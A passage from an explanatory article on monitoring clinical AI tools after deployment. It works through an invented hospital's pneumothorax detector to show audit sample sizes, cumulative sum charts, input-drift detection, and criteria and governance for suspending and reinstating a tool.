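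Suppose the tool and the radiologists had both missed five more pneumothoraces in a month. There would then be 25 in all, and the tool's sensitivity would be 72% instead of 90%. A random sample of 100 agreed negatives would have about a 57% chance of containing none of the five, in which case the auditors would still estimate sensitivity at 90%. If the sample contained just one, they would have to count it as about nine, because each sampled radiograph represents 9.3, and their estimate would fall to 18 ÷ 29.3, or 61%.

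Auditors would probably find more misses for the same effort if they sampled more heavily from radiographs that scored just below the tool's threshold. They would need to record how they chose each radiograph so that they could adjust the estimate for the uneven sampling.

### Pathology and follow-up

Later events can reveal errors that no reader noticed at the time. In breast screening, an interval cancer is one diagnosed after a negative mammogram and before the next one is due. *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations* reports that 93% of the cancers found at screening in Norway, but only 38% of the interval cancers, were among the 10% of mammograms that the AI scored as riskiest. An audit limited to cancers that the radiologists had found would have produced only the 93% figure.

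The delay is a serious drawback. In *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool*, a study of women with previous breast surgery or biopsy clips, the median time from a negative mammogram to a cancer diagnosis was 239 days. The AI had located the cancer in only three of 18 cases.

Counting every interval cancer as a miss would also be unfair. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025) report that radiologists who re-examined the mammograms of 119 women with interval cancers saw no sign of cancer in 82 cases. Some tumours had presumably grown since the mammogram, and others may have been present but invisible on it.

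Clots raise the reverse problem, because they can dissolve. Mansuri and colleagues looked at patients who had a dedicated scan within 30 days. The scan confirmed 42 of the 54 reported or possible clots that the tool had flagged, but only 19 of the 37 that the tool had not flagged. Some of the other 18 may have been false alarms by the radiologist, which the tool was right not to flag, and some may have been real clots that had cleared. These patients were also a selected group, since doctors order a second scan mainly when they suspect something.

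For pneumothorax, the invented hospital could search its records for patients with a negative report who had a chest drain or a CT scan showing a collapsed lung within the next few days. This search would take little time and would probably find the most dangerous misses. Small pneumothoraces often heal without treatment, so the hospital could find most of the missed ones only by re-reading the images.

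## How large must an audit be to detect a decline in time?

Even an audit with a perfect reference standard can be too small to show that a tool has got worse. Suppose the sensitivity of the invented hospital's pneumothorax tool falls from 90% to 80%. In a typical month it will miss four of the 20 collapsed lungs instead of two. But a tool with 90% sensitivity would miss four or more in about 13% of months by chance, so one such month is only weak evidence of a decline. A month with two misses doesn't rule out a decline either, because that result is compatible with a true sensitivity as low as 72%.

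### Counting true cases

To work out how many cases it needs, the hospital has to decide how often it can tolerate being wrong. A common choice is a 5% chance of a false alarm if sensitivity hasn't changed and an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it has. Statisticians call the 80% the test's power. The hospital only wants to know whether the tool has got worse, so it can use a one-sided test, which ignores improvements:

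true cases needed = [(1.645 × √(0.9 × 0.1) + 0.84 × √(0.8 × 0.2)) ÷ (0.9 − 0.8)]² ≈ 69

The figures 1.645 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and the 80%.

Only patients who really have a pneumothorax count towards the 69. At a prevalence of 2%, the hospital needs about 3,450 radiographs to find that many, which takes nearly three and a half months. By then the weakened tool will have missed about 14 collapsed lungs instead of seven.

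The formula is an approximation. Counting whole patients, the hospital would raise an alarm at 12 or more misses out of 69, which would give a false alarm 4% of the time and detect the fall 75% of the time. The formula also treats the original 90% as exact. If that figure came from an earlier audit of the same size, the hospital would need about 157 true cases from before the change and 157 from after it. Collecting each set would take nearly eight months.

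The size of the fall matters a great deal:

| Sensitivity falls from 90% to | True cases needed | Radiographs | Time at 1,000 a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 253 | 12,650 | Over a year |
| 80% | 69 | 3,450 | Three and a half months |
| 70% | 20 | 1,000 | One month |

An audit can detect a rise in false flags much sooner, because patients without a pneumothorax are plentiful. Detecting a fall in specificity from 95% to 90% takes about 150 of them, and the hospital takes X-rays of that many in under five days.

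Collecting a given number of cases takes longer for a subgroup. If a fifth of the pneumothoraces appear on images from portable bedside machines, the hospital sees four such cases a month and needs more than 17 months to collect 69. It's still worth auditing subgroups separately, because a problem with one type of machine can be severe. If sensitivity on bedside images fell from 90% to 60%, the hospital would need only 13 bedside cases to detect the drop, or just over three months of data. Overall sensitivity would fall only to 84%, and detecting that would take 179 cases, or nine months.

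Pooling data helps when hospitals share the cause of the decline. Five hospitals of this size would together collect 69 cases in about three weeks, which is a strong argument for registries if the suspected cause is a software update. If the cause is one hospital's new scanner, data from the other four would mostly dilute the evidence.

### Comparing two audits

The Royal College of Radiologists gives an example in which disagreement between the AI and radiologists on pneumothorax cases rises from 3% to 8% over two consecutive audits. The College suggests that this could prompt a targeted review and closer monitoring. It leaves sample size, audit frequency and thresholds for action to local governance meetings. The example doesn't include the number of cases, so readers can't judge whether the rise is more than chance variation.

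| Cases in each audit | Disagreements | p |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3, then 8 | 0.12 |
| 200 | 6, then 16 | 0.03 |

Here p is the probability of a difference at least this large, in either direction, if the underlying rate had not changed. The rise could easily be chance with 100 cases in each audit, but this is less likely with 200. Reviewing eight cases at three minutes each takes 24 minutes, so a hospital could reasonably review them on the weaker evidence, though it would want more evidence before withdrawing a useful tool.

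The overall disagreement rate is a poor measure for detecting extra misses. If the invented hospital's tool began to miss four pneumothoraces a month instead of two, disagreements would rise from 51 to 53 in 1,000 radiographs. Detecting that change with the usual error rates would take about 76,000 radiographs, or more than six years. An audit that counted misses separately would take three and a half months.

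### Testing every month

Waiting three and a half months for one test is unattractive, so a hospital may prefer to test every month. But each test at the 5% level is another chance of a false alarm. If nothing changes all year, the chance of at least one is:

1 − 0.95¹² = 46%

The standard correction divides the 5% by 12, which gives each monthly test a false alarm rate of about 0.4% but makes it much less likely to detect a decline. With 20 true cases a month, a test at the 5% level raises an alarm at five misses and has a 37% chance each month of detecting a fall to 80%. After the correction, an alarm requires seven misses, and the chance drops to 9%.

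Both versions also ignore the results of earlier months. Four misses every month from January to June would be strong evidence of a decline, but neither rule would trigger an alarm in any of those months.

### The cumulative sum chart

A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, carries the evidence forward from one case to the next. *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart* describes its frequent use in monitoring surgeons. To apply it to the pneumothorax tool, the hospital specifies an acceptable miss rate, 10%, and a miss rate it wants to detect, 20%. It then updates a running score after every confirmed pneumothorax:

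1. Start at zero.
2. If the tool missed the case, add ln(0.2 ÷ 0.1) = 0.69.
3. If the tool detected it, add ln(0.8 ÷ 0.9) = −0.12.
4. If the sum is below zero, reset it to zero.
5. If the sum exceeds a set limit, raise an alarm.

The weights reflect how strongly each result favours one miss rate over the other. A miss is twice as likely from a tool that misses 20% of cases as from one that misses 10%, while a detection is only slightly less likely from the worse tool. A miss therefore changes the sum more than a detection does, and it takes about six detections to cancel one miss.

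Here is a short run with the limit set at 2:

| Case | Tool's result | Change | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detected | −0.12 | 0 (reset from −0.12) |
| 2 | Missed | +0.69 | 0.69 |
| 3 | Detected | −0.12 | 0.57 |
| 4 | Detected | −0.12 | 0.45 |
| 5 | Missed | +0.69 | 1.14 |
| 6 | Detected | −0.12 | 1.02 |
| 7 | Missed | +0.69 | 1.71 |
| 8 | Detected | −0.12 | 1.59 |
| 9 | Missed | +0.69 | 2.28: alarm |

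The reset to zero in step 4 lets the chart respond quickly to a decline even after a run of good results, as explained in *Debate*, a paper on monitoring surgical performance. Without the reset, 100 detections in a row would take the sum to −12, and a tool that then failed completely would have to miss 21 cases before the alarm sounded.

The choice of limit trades false alarms against delay. For this chart, starting from zero, the averages are roughly:

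| Limit | Cases until a false alarm, if sensitivity stays at 90% | Cases until an alarm, if sensitivity is 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 184 (nine months) | 32 (about seven weeks) |
| 3 | 630 (over two and a half years) | 53 (under three months) |
| 4 | 1,700 (seven years) | 73 (over three and a half months) |

A limit of 3 looks sensible for the invented hospital. On average the chart would detect the fall after 53 cases, somewhat sooner than the 69-case audit, and it would do so whenever the fall began. A fixed audit loses power if the tool gets worse halfway through, because it mixes cases from before and after the decline. The chart's 53 cases is an average, so an unlucky hospital could wait much longer.

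A statistical tool can do the calculation for hospitals. A conference programme from SPIE, the optics and photonics society, describes one called AIM-CU, which an FDA researcher presented. The user enters an acceptable false alarm rate, and the tool gives settings for the chart and estimates the detection delay.

The surgical version also adjusts for each operation's risk. The pneumothorax tool would need a similar adjustment, because otherwise a month with many tiny pneumothoraces would look like a decline. If the tool normally misses 30% of small pneumothoraces and 2% of large ones, missing a small one would add 0.49 to the sum and missing a large one would add 0.79.

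### When the truth arrives late

The chart can be updated only after someone establishes that a patient had a pneumothorax and whether the tool found it. If expert reviewers meet once a month, that can add up to a month to the delay. For a tool that predicts 30-day survival, the outcome isn't known for a month.

Feng, Phillips and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement*, suggest watching an earlier outcome, such as how well that tool predicts survival at five days. The substitute need not be perfect, since a false alarm leads only to an investigation. Dolin and colleagues mention billing codes and laboratory results as other substitutes, but warn that these can be noisy and become less reliable over time. For example, a change in billing rules could look like a fault in the software.

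Treatment can also hide a tool's true performance when an alert leads to care that prevents the predicted deterioration. If 40 of a tool's 100 alerts concern patients who would deteriorate without treatment, and treatment prevents this in 20 of them, the tool's positive predictive value will appear to be 20% instead of 40%. Feng and colleagues point out that the more effective the AI is, the faster its performance will seem to degrade. The cleanest remedy is to hide the alerts for a random group of patients, but this is ethically hard to defend once a tool appears to work. Statistical adjustment avoids that problem but relies on strong assumptions that must hold throughout monitoring.

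With autonomous tools, nobody produces the label. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, a paper on possible use in the UK, notes that the usual discrepancy audits disappear when radiologists no longer read the images. It proposes that radiologists report a random sample of the images the AI classified as normal. This is sensible, but the sample would have to be very large. If the invented hospital let its tool clear unflagged radiographs, about two in 933 would contain a missed pneumothorax. Detecting a doubling of that rate would take about 3,800 re-readings, or more than three years at 100 a month.

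### Signals that need no truth labels

A hospital can track some figures from the day the tool goes live without knowing which outputs are right. The simplest is the flag rate. At the invented hospital, the monthly number of flags will often vary by about eight in either direction by chance, which easily hides the loss of two flags when sensitivity falls to 80%. If specificity fell to 90%, monthly flags would rise from 67 to 116, and the increase would be obvious.

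The Royal College of Radiologists describes a breast-screening site where a routine software upgrade to the mammography system tripled the AI's recall rate, to nearly half of all studies. The site could see the problem without pathology results. Setting a new threshold for the upgraded system brought the rate back to normal.

The pattern of outputs can reveal subtler changes than the total. *Postdeployment Monitoring and Surveillance Methods, Guidelines, and Possibilities for AI in Radiology* (Venugopal, Khubchandani and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a weekly score measures how far a triage tool's outputs on one scanner have moved from their pattern at launch. The scanner was updated in week 6, and an alarm followed in week 7. The fault was in how the system prepared the images for the AI.

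Processing failures, like those of the two stopped tools at the Mayo Clinic, are the easiest signal to interpret, but they do not show whether the results that do arrive are accurate.

#### Changes in the images and data

Input monitoring compares recent scans or patient data with older ones. One method trains a second model to tell the two sets apart. If that model does better than chance, the inputs have changed.

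In *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms* (2024), Koch, Baumgartner and Berens tested this method and two others on simulated shifts in a set of 130,486 retinal images. The second model reliably detected changes in image quality and in the share of patients with other diseases with about 1,000 images, but it needed more than 30,000 to detect a change in the proportion of men and women. The false alarm rate stayed close to the chosen level. Such shifts can matter, because the sensitivity of the researchers' screening model ranged from 50% to 79% across ethnic groups.

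Sample size also limited detection in Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues' *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (2024), which used 239,235 chest X-rays from a Canadian hospital group. Their method detected a 40% increase in male patients when they compared sets of 4,000 images, but never when they compared sets of 500. The invented hospital would need four months to collect 4,000 images.

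The same researchers found that their method detected the arrival of COVID-19, after a delay, while the AI's average performance across 14 conditions hardly changed. They take this as a reason to monitor inputs as well as performance, but it is also a reason not to treat an input alarm as proof of harm. The stable average may also have masked problems with individual conditions, since scores for individual conditions moved more than the average did in their other experiments.

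Guan and Zhou (2026), in *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model*, show that a large change in input images can be harmless. They ran a tumour-detection model on tissue images from two hospitals whose scanners differed from those in the reference set. By one measure, images from the first hospital differed from the reference set about 130 times as much as ordinary samples do, and the model's area under the curve fell by about 0.25. Images from the second hospital differed about 270 times as much, but performance rose slightly.

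The model's confidence was a better guide to its accuracy. At the hospital where it failed, its estimates of the chance of a tumour clustered around 50%, and a score based on this clustering tracked the loss of accuracy without any labels. But this evidence comes from only two hospitals, and such a score would presumably miss a model that was wrong with high confidence.

An input alarm can also correctly detect a shift that has little effect on the model's output. *A global log for medical AI* (2025) reports that Clalit Health Services, an Israeli health organisation, monitored the 48 inputs of a model that predicts hospital admissions. In mid-2023 the monitoring system detected a shift in one input, a blood test called lactate dehydrogenase. The paper says that a shift in a more important input could have affected the final risk score, which implies that this one had little effect on it.

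### How charts perform on clinical data

*Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control* tested the cumulative sum chart on simulated streams of 100 images a day for two months. In the second month, the researchers increased the share of unsuitable images from at most 1% to a few per cent. When these were CT slices taken at the wrong angle, the chart raised an alarm two days after the change. A simpler chart, which reacts only when a day's average is more than three standard deviations from normal, raised an alarm on day 34, but most later days fell within its limits. When the unsuitable images were children's chest X-rays mixed in with adults', the cumulative sum chart also reacted quickly, but it had given false alarms before the change. The alarms did not identify what had changed, so staff would have had to find out.

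This chart can detect a decline within days because every image adds to it. A chart of missed pneumothoraces at the hypothetical hospital gets only 20 new cases a month.

*KAISEN* (2026) shows the trade-off between delay and false alarms for risk-prediction models. The researchers ran the chart 48 times, three times for each of 16 diseases. Each run consisted of 40 successive batches of data, and they introduced a shift halfway through.

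| Alarm limit, in standard deviations | Shifts detected | Median delay when detected | False alarms in all runs | Average batches between false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 41 of 48 | 0 batches | 59 | 10 |
| 6 | 40 of 48 | 1 batch | 27 | 21 |
| 8 | 38 of 48 | 2 batches | 11 | 52 |

Doubling the limit removed four-fifths of the false alarms but meant three fewer detections and a delay of two batches. That seems worthwhile if a batch takes a week to collect, but less so if it takes three months. Even the most sensitive setting missed seven of the 48 shifts, which the delay figures exclude.

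*Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* ran two commercial chest X-ray tools on past images inside two NHS trusts. For each finding, a chart tracked whether the tool reported it more or less often than expected from the patients' age and sex. The researchers used simulation to set each chart's limit so that the chance of a false alarm was about 5%. On 898 X-rays at one trust, the charts signalled changes in three findings for one tool and one finding for the other.

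Some of those signals may be due to chance, because the researchers didn't correct for running many charts at once. With 40 charts, for example, a 5% false alarm rate would produce two false signals on average. The researchers couldn't check the results at the other trust because the system there had deleted the raw monitoring data after 30 days. A hospital that needs three and a half months to detect a decline has to keep its data considerably longer than that.

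The study also shows that a small chart can miss a change. At the second trust, readers' agreement with the AI rose from about 70% to a little over 80% across ten sessions, according to a model that combined all four readers. But none of the four individual charts, with 180 cases each, crossed its limit.

### The case for statistically valid monitoring

Dolin and colleagues argue that hospitals should replace occasional manual checks with "statistically valid" tests, meaning that the hospital states in advance how often each test will raise a false alarm and how often it will miss a real change. They also want separate tests for changes in the data and changes in performance, an approach the pathology results strongly support.

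An audit can test for a decline in performance in two ways. A deviation test checks whether performance has fallen by more than a tolerable amount since launch, and a specification test checks whether it is now below a fixed minimum. The results can differ. With a tolerance of five points and a minimum of 80%, a tool whose sensitivity falls from 95% to 85% fails the deviation test but meets the specification, while one that falls from 82% to 79% passes the deviation test but misses the specification. A hospital probably needs both tests, because otherwise a tool can decline a few points at a time, with each new version becoming the baseline for the next.

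The tolerance addresses a common objection to statistical monitoring, that a change can be statistically significant without being clinically meaningful (Davis, Embí and Matheny, 2024, *Sustainable deployment of clinical prediction tools*). A national registry with 100,000 true cases would detect a drop of half a point, which hardly any clinician would care about, but a five-point tolerance would prevent that drop from raising an alarm.

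With the tolerance, though, a single hospital needs many more cases. If sensitivity has really fallen from 90% to 80%, showing that it has fallen at all takes 69 true cases, while showing that it has fallen by more than five percentage points takes about 342, or 17 months at the invented hospital. Under both proposed tests, the tool counts as acceptable until the data show otherwise, so it will nearly always pass a small audit. For a high-risk tool, a hospital could reverse the burden of proof and require regular evidence that sensitivity is still above the minimum.

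Dolin and colleagues recognise that labels are the main constraint. To address this, they discuss having experts label the cases the model is least certain about, since errors tend to cluster there. They also propose searching for the patient group, above a minimum size, with the largest fall in performance. This could find the bedside-image problem described above, but a search through dozens of groups will also turn up some that look bad by chance, so the hospital would need to confirm the result on new cases.

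The paper compares its approach with three alternatives. Models that keep learning from new data can adapt quickly, but they need frequent labels and make it hard to tell which version produced an error. Bayesian methods estimate when a change happened, but they depend on prior assumptions that hospitals can rarely justify. Conformal methods, which track the width of a model's range of plausible answers, tend to react only after performance has suffered. These criticisms seem fair, but the paper argues for them without testing the methods against each other on hospital data.

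The framework's tests compare a period before a change with a period after it, and the paper lists gradual decline, especially within subgroups, as an unsolved problem. It doesn't cover language models, so it offers little help with notes they draft. Davis and colleagues would keep user complaints as a last resort alongside automatic monitoring, partly because users notice things that accuracy figures don't show. For example, a sepsis alert may be accurate but reach the nurse an hour late, and a chart of its predictions wouldn't show the delay.

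## When should a tool be suspended, and who decides?

An alarm from an audit or a chart means a tool has probably got worse, but patients may still be better off with it than without it. A hospital should therefore decide before launch how large a decline would justify suspension. That makes it harder for a department that has paid for a tool, and got used to it, to explain away a bad audit.

The invented hospital could write its main criterion for the pneumothorax tool like this:

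| Part | What the hospital writes down |
|---|---|
| Measure | Confirmed pneumothoraces that the tool missed |
| Limit | 12 or more misses |
| Minimum number of cases | 69 confirmed pneumothoraces |
| Breaches in a row | One is enough |
| Authority | The radiologist on duty can stop the tool, and the AI governance group decides when it returns |
| Fallback | Radiologists read without the tool and take emergency patients first |
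| Test for return | The repaired tool finds at least 203 of 240 stored pneumothoraces |

The 12 misses and 69 cases come from the earlier calculation, which gave a 4% chance of a false alarm and a 75% chance of detecting a fall to 80% sensitivity. Without a minimum number of cases, a rule such as "suspend if the tool misses more than 17%" would apply after a single miss in five cases, and a tool with 90% sensitivity misses at least one of five cases about 41% of the time.

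### Care with and without the tool

The limit should depend on how patients would fare without the tool. Suppose radiologists at the invented hospital reported 17 of 20 pneumothoraces a month while the tool ran in shadow mode. Now that they see its outputs, they report 19 (all 18 the tool flags and one of the two it misses). They also accept one in ten of its 49 false flags, which adds about five false findings a month.

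Comparing two extra diagnoses with five extra errors requires a weight. If the hospital counts one missed pneumothorax as heavily as five false findings, then:

net benefit = 5 × extra pneumothoraces found − extra false findings

The tool scores 10 − 5 = 5, so it is worth keeping. If it later found only one extra pneumothorax and added ten false findings, it would score 5 − 10 = −5, and patients would be better off without it.

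The hospital can turn this into limits on the figures that an audit measures. Suppose the radiologists go on reporting every pneumothorax that the tool flags, half of those it misses and one in ten of its false flags:

| | Specificity 95% (5 extra false findings) | Specificity 90% (10 extra false findings) |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity 90% (2 extra cases) | 10 against 5: keep | 10 against 10: no net benefit |
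| Sensitivity 80% (1 extra case) | 5 against 5: no net benefit | 5 against 10: suspend |

The tool stops being worthwhile when sensitivity falls to 80% or specificity falls to 90%, even if the other figure holds steady. Smaller declines in both can have the same effect. At 84% sensitivity and 91% specificity, the tool would be within both limits, but it would add about nine false findings a month and find 1.4 extra cases, which are enough to offset only seven. The hospital should therefore calculate the combined score as well.

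The score depends as much on the radiologists' behaviour as on the software's. If they began to accept one in five false flags, the score would fall to zero even if the tool did not change.

The 80% figure also refers to true sensitivity, which an audit can only estimate. A tool with a true sensitivity of exactly 80% misses about 14 of 69 cases on average, so a limit of 14 misses would catch it only about half the time. The criterion therefore uses a limit of 12.

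### Who sets the weights?

*AI-enabled cardiovascular devices*, a playbook for monitoring heart-related AI, recommends that hospitals and manufacturers justify their tolerances by balancing intended use against clinical harm. People will disagree about that balance. Radiologists handle the false flags, while emergency doctors see the patients sent home with a missed collapsed lung. Patients are exposed to both errors and probably deserve a say. The vendor shouldn't have a vote, because if its tool flags freely, it benefits from a high weight on missed cases.

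The group doesn't need to agree on exactly how many false findings are as bad as one missed pneumothorax. At launch the tool finds two extra cases and adds five false findings, so anyone who gives a missed case a weight above 2.5 false findings should want to keep it. After the decline to one extra case and ten false findings, the break-even weight is 10. Members whose weights range from 4 to 8 would all keep the tool at launch and suspend it after the decline. The hospital should collect the weights before anyone sees the audit results, because afterwards it is easy to justify raising a weight from 5 to 12 to keep a popular tool.

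A hospital can check the weight against how its doctors already act. If a miss counts as much as five false findings, doctors should act on a suspected pneumothorax when its probability is above one in six, because at one in six they would be right once for every five times they were wrong. If they normally act at one in 20, their behaviour implies a weight of 19. *From static snapshots to longitudinal trajectories*, a review of AI in women's reproductive health, recommends testing a range of clinically credible thresholds and asking whether the action that follows is reversible.

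Whether the harm can be reversed could change the answer. Most false findings might lead only to a repeat X-ray, but some could lead to a needless chest drain. If one of the five monthly false findings led to a drain, and the hospital weighted it as heavily as a missed pneumothorax, the launch score would change from 10 against 5 to 10 against 9.

### The cost of suspending too readily

Suspending a sound tool also harms patients. Each month without it, radiologists miss two pneumothoraces they would have found with it, while five patients are spared a false finding. By the hospital's weights, that is a net loss of 5 a month. Keeping the tool after the decline described above causes the same net loss. Because the two losses are equal, the hospital should suspend a tool that it believes is more likely than not to have declined that far, even if the evidence falls short of the usual 5% significance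 level. If the review is quick, suspension is justified at an even lower probability, because a needless suspension would last a week, while an unnoticed decline could continue until the next audit.

The comparison with unaided care gets less reliable over time because the figure of 17 in 20 dates from before launch. If radiologists who have grown used to the tool would now find only 16 without it, the declined tool would be finding two extra cases instead of one, and its score would be 10 against 10.

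Some hospitals may want to require two breaches in a row. Take a monthly rule that counts five or more misses among 20 cases as a breach:

| | One breach | Two breaches in a row |
|---|---|---|
| Average time until a needless suspension, at 90% sensitivity | 23 months | About 47 years |
| Average time until suspension, at 80% sensitivity | Under 3 months | 10 months |

Requiring a second breach before suspending a tool nearly eliminates needless suspensions, but it leaves a weakened tool in use for about seven more months. It seems better to let one breach trigger a milder response.

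### Graded responses

Between carrying on and switching off, a hospital can watch the tool more closely or restrict its use. The invented hospital might set these triggers:

| Response | Trigger | What staff do |
|---|---|---|
| Closer monitoring | Five or more misses in a month with 20 confirmed cases | Adjudicate disagreements every week and re-read a sample of unflagged radiographs |
| Restricted use | Four or more misses among 13 cases on bedside images | Stop running the tool on bedside images |
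| Suspension | 12 or more misses among 69 cases, or eight or more in one month | Hide every output from clinicians and start a review |
| Retirement | The repaired version fails the test for return, or nobody can find the fault | Remove the tool permanently |

The limit of eight missed cases in one month is meant to catch sudden failures. A tool with 90% sensitivity would reach it by chance about once in 200 years, while one whose sensitivity had fallen to 60% would reach it in more than half of all months.

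Restricted use works when the fault is confined to a group that the routing software can recognise. *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation* describes a trial design that takes this approach with a sepsis algorithm. If a periodic analysis suggests harm to one group of patients, the researchers stop the algorithm for that group only. Those patients return to standard care, and the researchers retrain the algorithm on the data collected in the meantime before they reintroduce it.

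An invented case from the Royal College of Radiologists shows why the restricted group needs its own plan. A hospital's triage tool moves abnormal head scans up the queue but is approved only for adults. A radiographer notices an abnormality on the scan of a child with bleeding inside the skull but assumes that the tool will flag it, and the report comes several hours late. The department then keeps the tool for adults and sends every child's head scan to the top of the list, whether or not anyone suspects a problem.

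#### Events that justify stopping at once

If routing software sends children's chest X-rays to an adult tool, or attaches results to the wrong patient, a single confirmed case shows that the process is broken, and no statistical analysis is needed. The hospital should immediately stop using the tool for the affected scans and check how many others had the same fault.

A serious missed case is harder to judge. The invented hospital's tool misses two pneumothoraces a month when it works as promised, so a rule to stop after any miss would suspend it almost every month. If the tool sees 14 large pneumothoraces a month and normally misses 2% of them, a rule limited to those would still suspend it about every three and a half months. Two such misses in the same week would happen by chance only about once in nine years. A sensible rule might therefore require someone to examine any missed large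 pneumothorax the same day, and to suspend the tool if a second follows within a week or if the first has a cause that could recur, such as a new image format.

### Who can stop it, and who can restart it?

The American College of Radiology's *ACR-SIIM Practice Parameter for Imaging Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, in the version put to the college's Council, leaves each practice to decide who may take a tool offline. It also calls for an impartial governance group that keeps minutes of its criteria for rolling back or retiring a tool. A member who has asked for a tool should stand aside when the group discusses whether to adopt it. The same rule would make sense for suspension, although the person who asked for the tool could still give evidence, since they often know the most about it.

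*AI Morbidity and Mortality* (2026), which adapts hospitals' traditional meetings about deaths and complications to AI failures, proposes a review authority that is operationally independent of AI development and vendor relationships. It would report to the hospital's existing patient safety or quality structure. The Royal College of Radiologists wants one named person to be responsible for monitoring and update the clinical director regularly.

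A committee that meets monthly is too slow to stop a tool overnight. By the weights above, a needless overnight suspension does about a thirtieth of the harm of a needless month-long one, so the hospital can safely let the radiologist on duty suspend the tool. The decision to restart it should go to a group that has seen the evidence, because the pressure to restart comes from people who miss the tool. Waiting a few days for that group does some harm if the tool is sound, but less than putting a faulty tool back into use until the next audit.

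The person with authority to suspend a tool must also be able to turn it off. Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues (2026), in *The EU AI Act*, describe an invented cancer centre where the clinical lead for AI can immediately disable a tool's treatment recommendations while its display of patient data keeps working. If stopping a tool requires a call to the vendor's helpdesk during office hours, that person can't stop it without the vendor, or at all on a night or weekend. An annual practice run would reveal this problem.

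### The fallback

If a software update caused the fault, the simplest fallback is an earlier version. If a new scanner caused the decline, the earlier version may do no better, and the hospital has to work without the tool. According to the American College of Radiology's text, staff should be able to go back to working without AI during an outage, and there should be a procedure for telling everyone affected how long it may last and what to do in the meantime. Hospitals can use the same preparations for a suspension.

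Suspending the pneumothorax tool mostly changes the order in which images are read. Suspending a drafting tool can be more disruptive. The Northwestern internist who now checks drafts instead of typing notes would lose about two hours a day. A hospital that suspended the software across all its clinics might have to cancel appointments, and managers who foresee this will be reluctant to suspend it. Agreeing in advance which appointments to shorten would make the suspension criterion more credible.

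### The test for return

A suspended tool should normally go back into shadow mode, because switching it off completely would also stop the hospital from collecting the evidence it needs to decide whether to bring the tool back.

Once a tool has been suspended, the burden of proof should be reversed, so that the tool stays out of use until data show that it is good enough. The invented hospital has about 240 confirmed pneumothoraces from the past year in its archive, and the repaired tool could analyse them in a day. The hospital could set the pass mark at 203 detections. If the tool's sensitivity were only 80%, it would pass less than 5% of the time, and if its sensitivity were back at 90%, it would almost certainly pass. The hospital should also check specificity on radiographs of healthy lungs, since a vendor can raise sensitivity by lowering the threshold. None of the test images should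 have been used to retrain the tool.

Old images are of little use if a new scanner caused the problem. The hospital would then need about 83 new cases in shadow mode to have an 80% chance of passing a sound tool, and collecting them would take just over four months. Without the two extra cases the tool catches each month, eight patients would miss a timely diagnosis during the wait, so the hospital might reasonably bring the tool back earlier and monitor it more closely.

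Yousef, Attia and colleagues (2026) warn in *High Time for Pathology AI* against automatically retraining a model whenever its data shift. They want laboratories to investigate the cause first and, where the change warrants it, validate the tool again before reactivating it. A contract can speed up the investigation. In Dennstädt and colleagues' hypothetical cancer centre, the vendor must explain the cause of any high-priority incident within 48 hours. According to *AI Morbidity and Mortality*, each review should end with a corrective action, a person accountable for it and a plan for follow-up.

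The review also has to cover patients whose scans the tool read before the suspension. By the time an audit reaches 69 cases, the tool will have read about 3,450 chest X-rays. Running the repaired tool on all of them and re-reading only those it newly flags would be much quicker than re-reading every one.

### What published criteria say

Guidance for hospitals mostly lists what to measure without setting limits. Two research documents are more specific. *AEGIS* (Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework from the Karolinska Institutet and other Swedish institutions for manufacturers that retrain their models. *Development and validation of a voice-based conversational artificial intelligence coaching agent* is the protocol for a trial of an AI coach for anxious athletes.

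| Source | Measure | Limit | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Royal College of Radiologists | Disagreement between AI and radiologists | A rise from 3% to 8%, as an example | Targeted review and closer monitoring |
| American College of Radiology | Children's results, misrouted scans and overrides | No number | Practices should consider stop rules |
| Yousef and colleagues | Important errors, subgroups, delays and other measures | No number | Investigation at a warning limit, suspension if safety is threatened |
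| Afdideh and colleagues | Sensitivity and changes in inputs, for sepsis | 65% sensitivity, or a shift in over 90% of inputs | Rejection of a new version, or an alarm about the one in use |
| *Development and validation of a voice-based conversational artificial intelligence coaching agent* | Safety alerts and psychiatric emergencies | Two top-level alerts, or one suicide attempt | Immediate suspension of the trial |

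The Royal College of Radiologists also lists temporary suspension as a possible response to rising disagreement or falling sensitivity. Disagreement would be a poor basis for suspension, because it could lead a hospital to suspend a useful tool before one that finds no extra cases. The invented hospital's tool disagrees with the radiologists on 5.1% of radiographs at launch. If extra false flags raised this to 8%, the tool would add about eight false findings a month and still be worth keeping, at 10 against 8. If its sensitivity fell to 70%, disagreement would rise only to 5.5%, but the tool would find no extra cases.

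The American College of Radiology's three suggested stop rules all concern children: a significant decline in a tool's performance on them, repeated misrouting of their scans, and a persistently high rate of overrides. Children are a sensible priority because many tools have had little testing on them, but they are also the group in which a hospital will find a decline hardest to measure. A hospital that saw one child with a pneumothorax a month would need nearly six years to collect 69 cases. Misrouting and overrides show up much sooner, though overrides are hard to interpret. *From static snapshots to longitudinal trajectories* points out that clinicians may systematically override a tool because of patients' preferences or awkward workflows, as well as because the model is wrong.

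Yousef and colleagues decline to propose universal cut-offs, which is reasonable because the right limit depends on how common the condition is, how well the clinicians perform without the tool, and how they weigh false positives against false negatives. A limit copied from another hospital could easily be wrong. But professional bodies could publish worked examples, with their assumptions stated, to give small departments a starting point.

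#### The numbers in AEGIS

AEGIS separates the decision about a new version from the check on whether the version in use is safe. Each new version gets one of four decisions: approval, conditional approval, clinical review or rejection. A separate alarm goes off if the performance of the version in use falls below a minimum or too far below its earlier level, or if its input data differ greatly from earlier data. The worst result is a rejection together with an alarm, because the current version is unsafe and the manufacturer has no replacement ready. The hospital then needs a fallback without AI.

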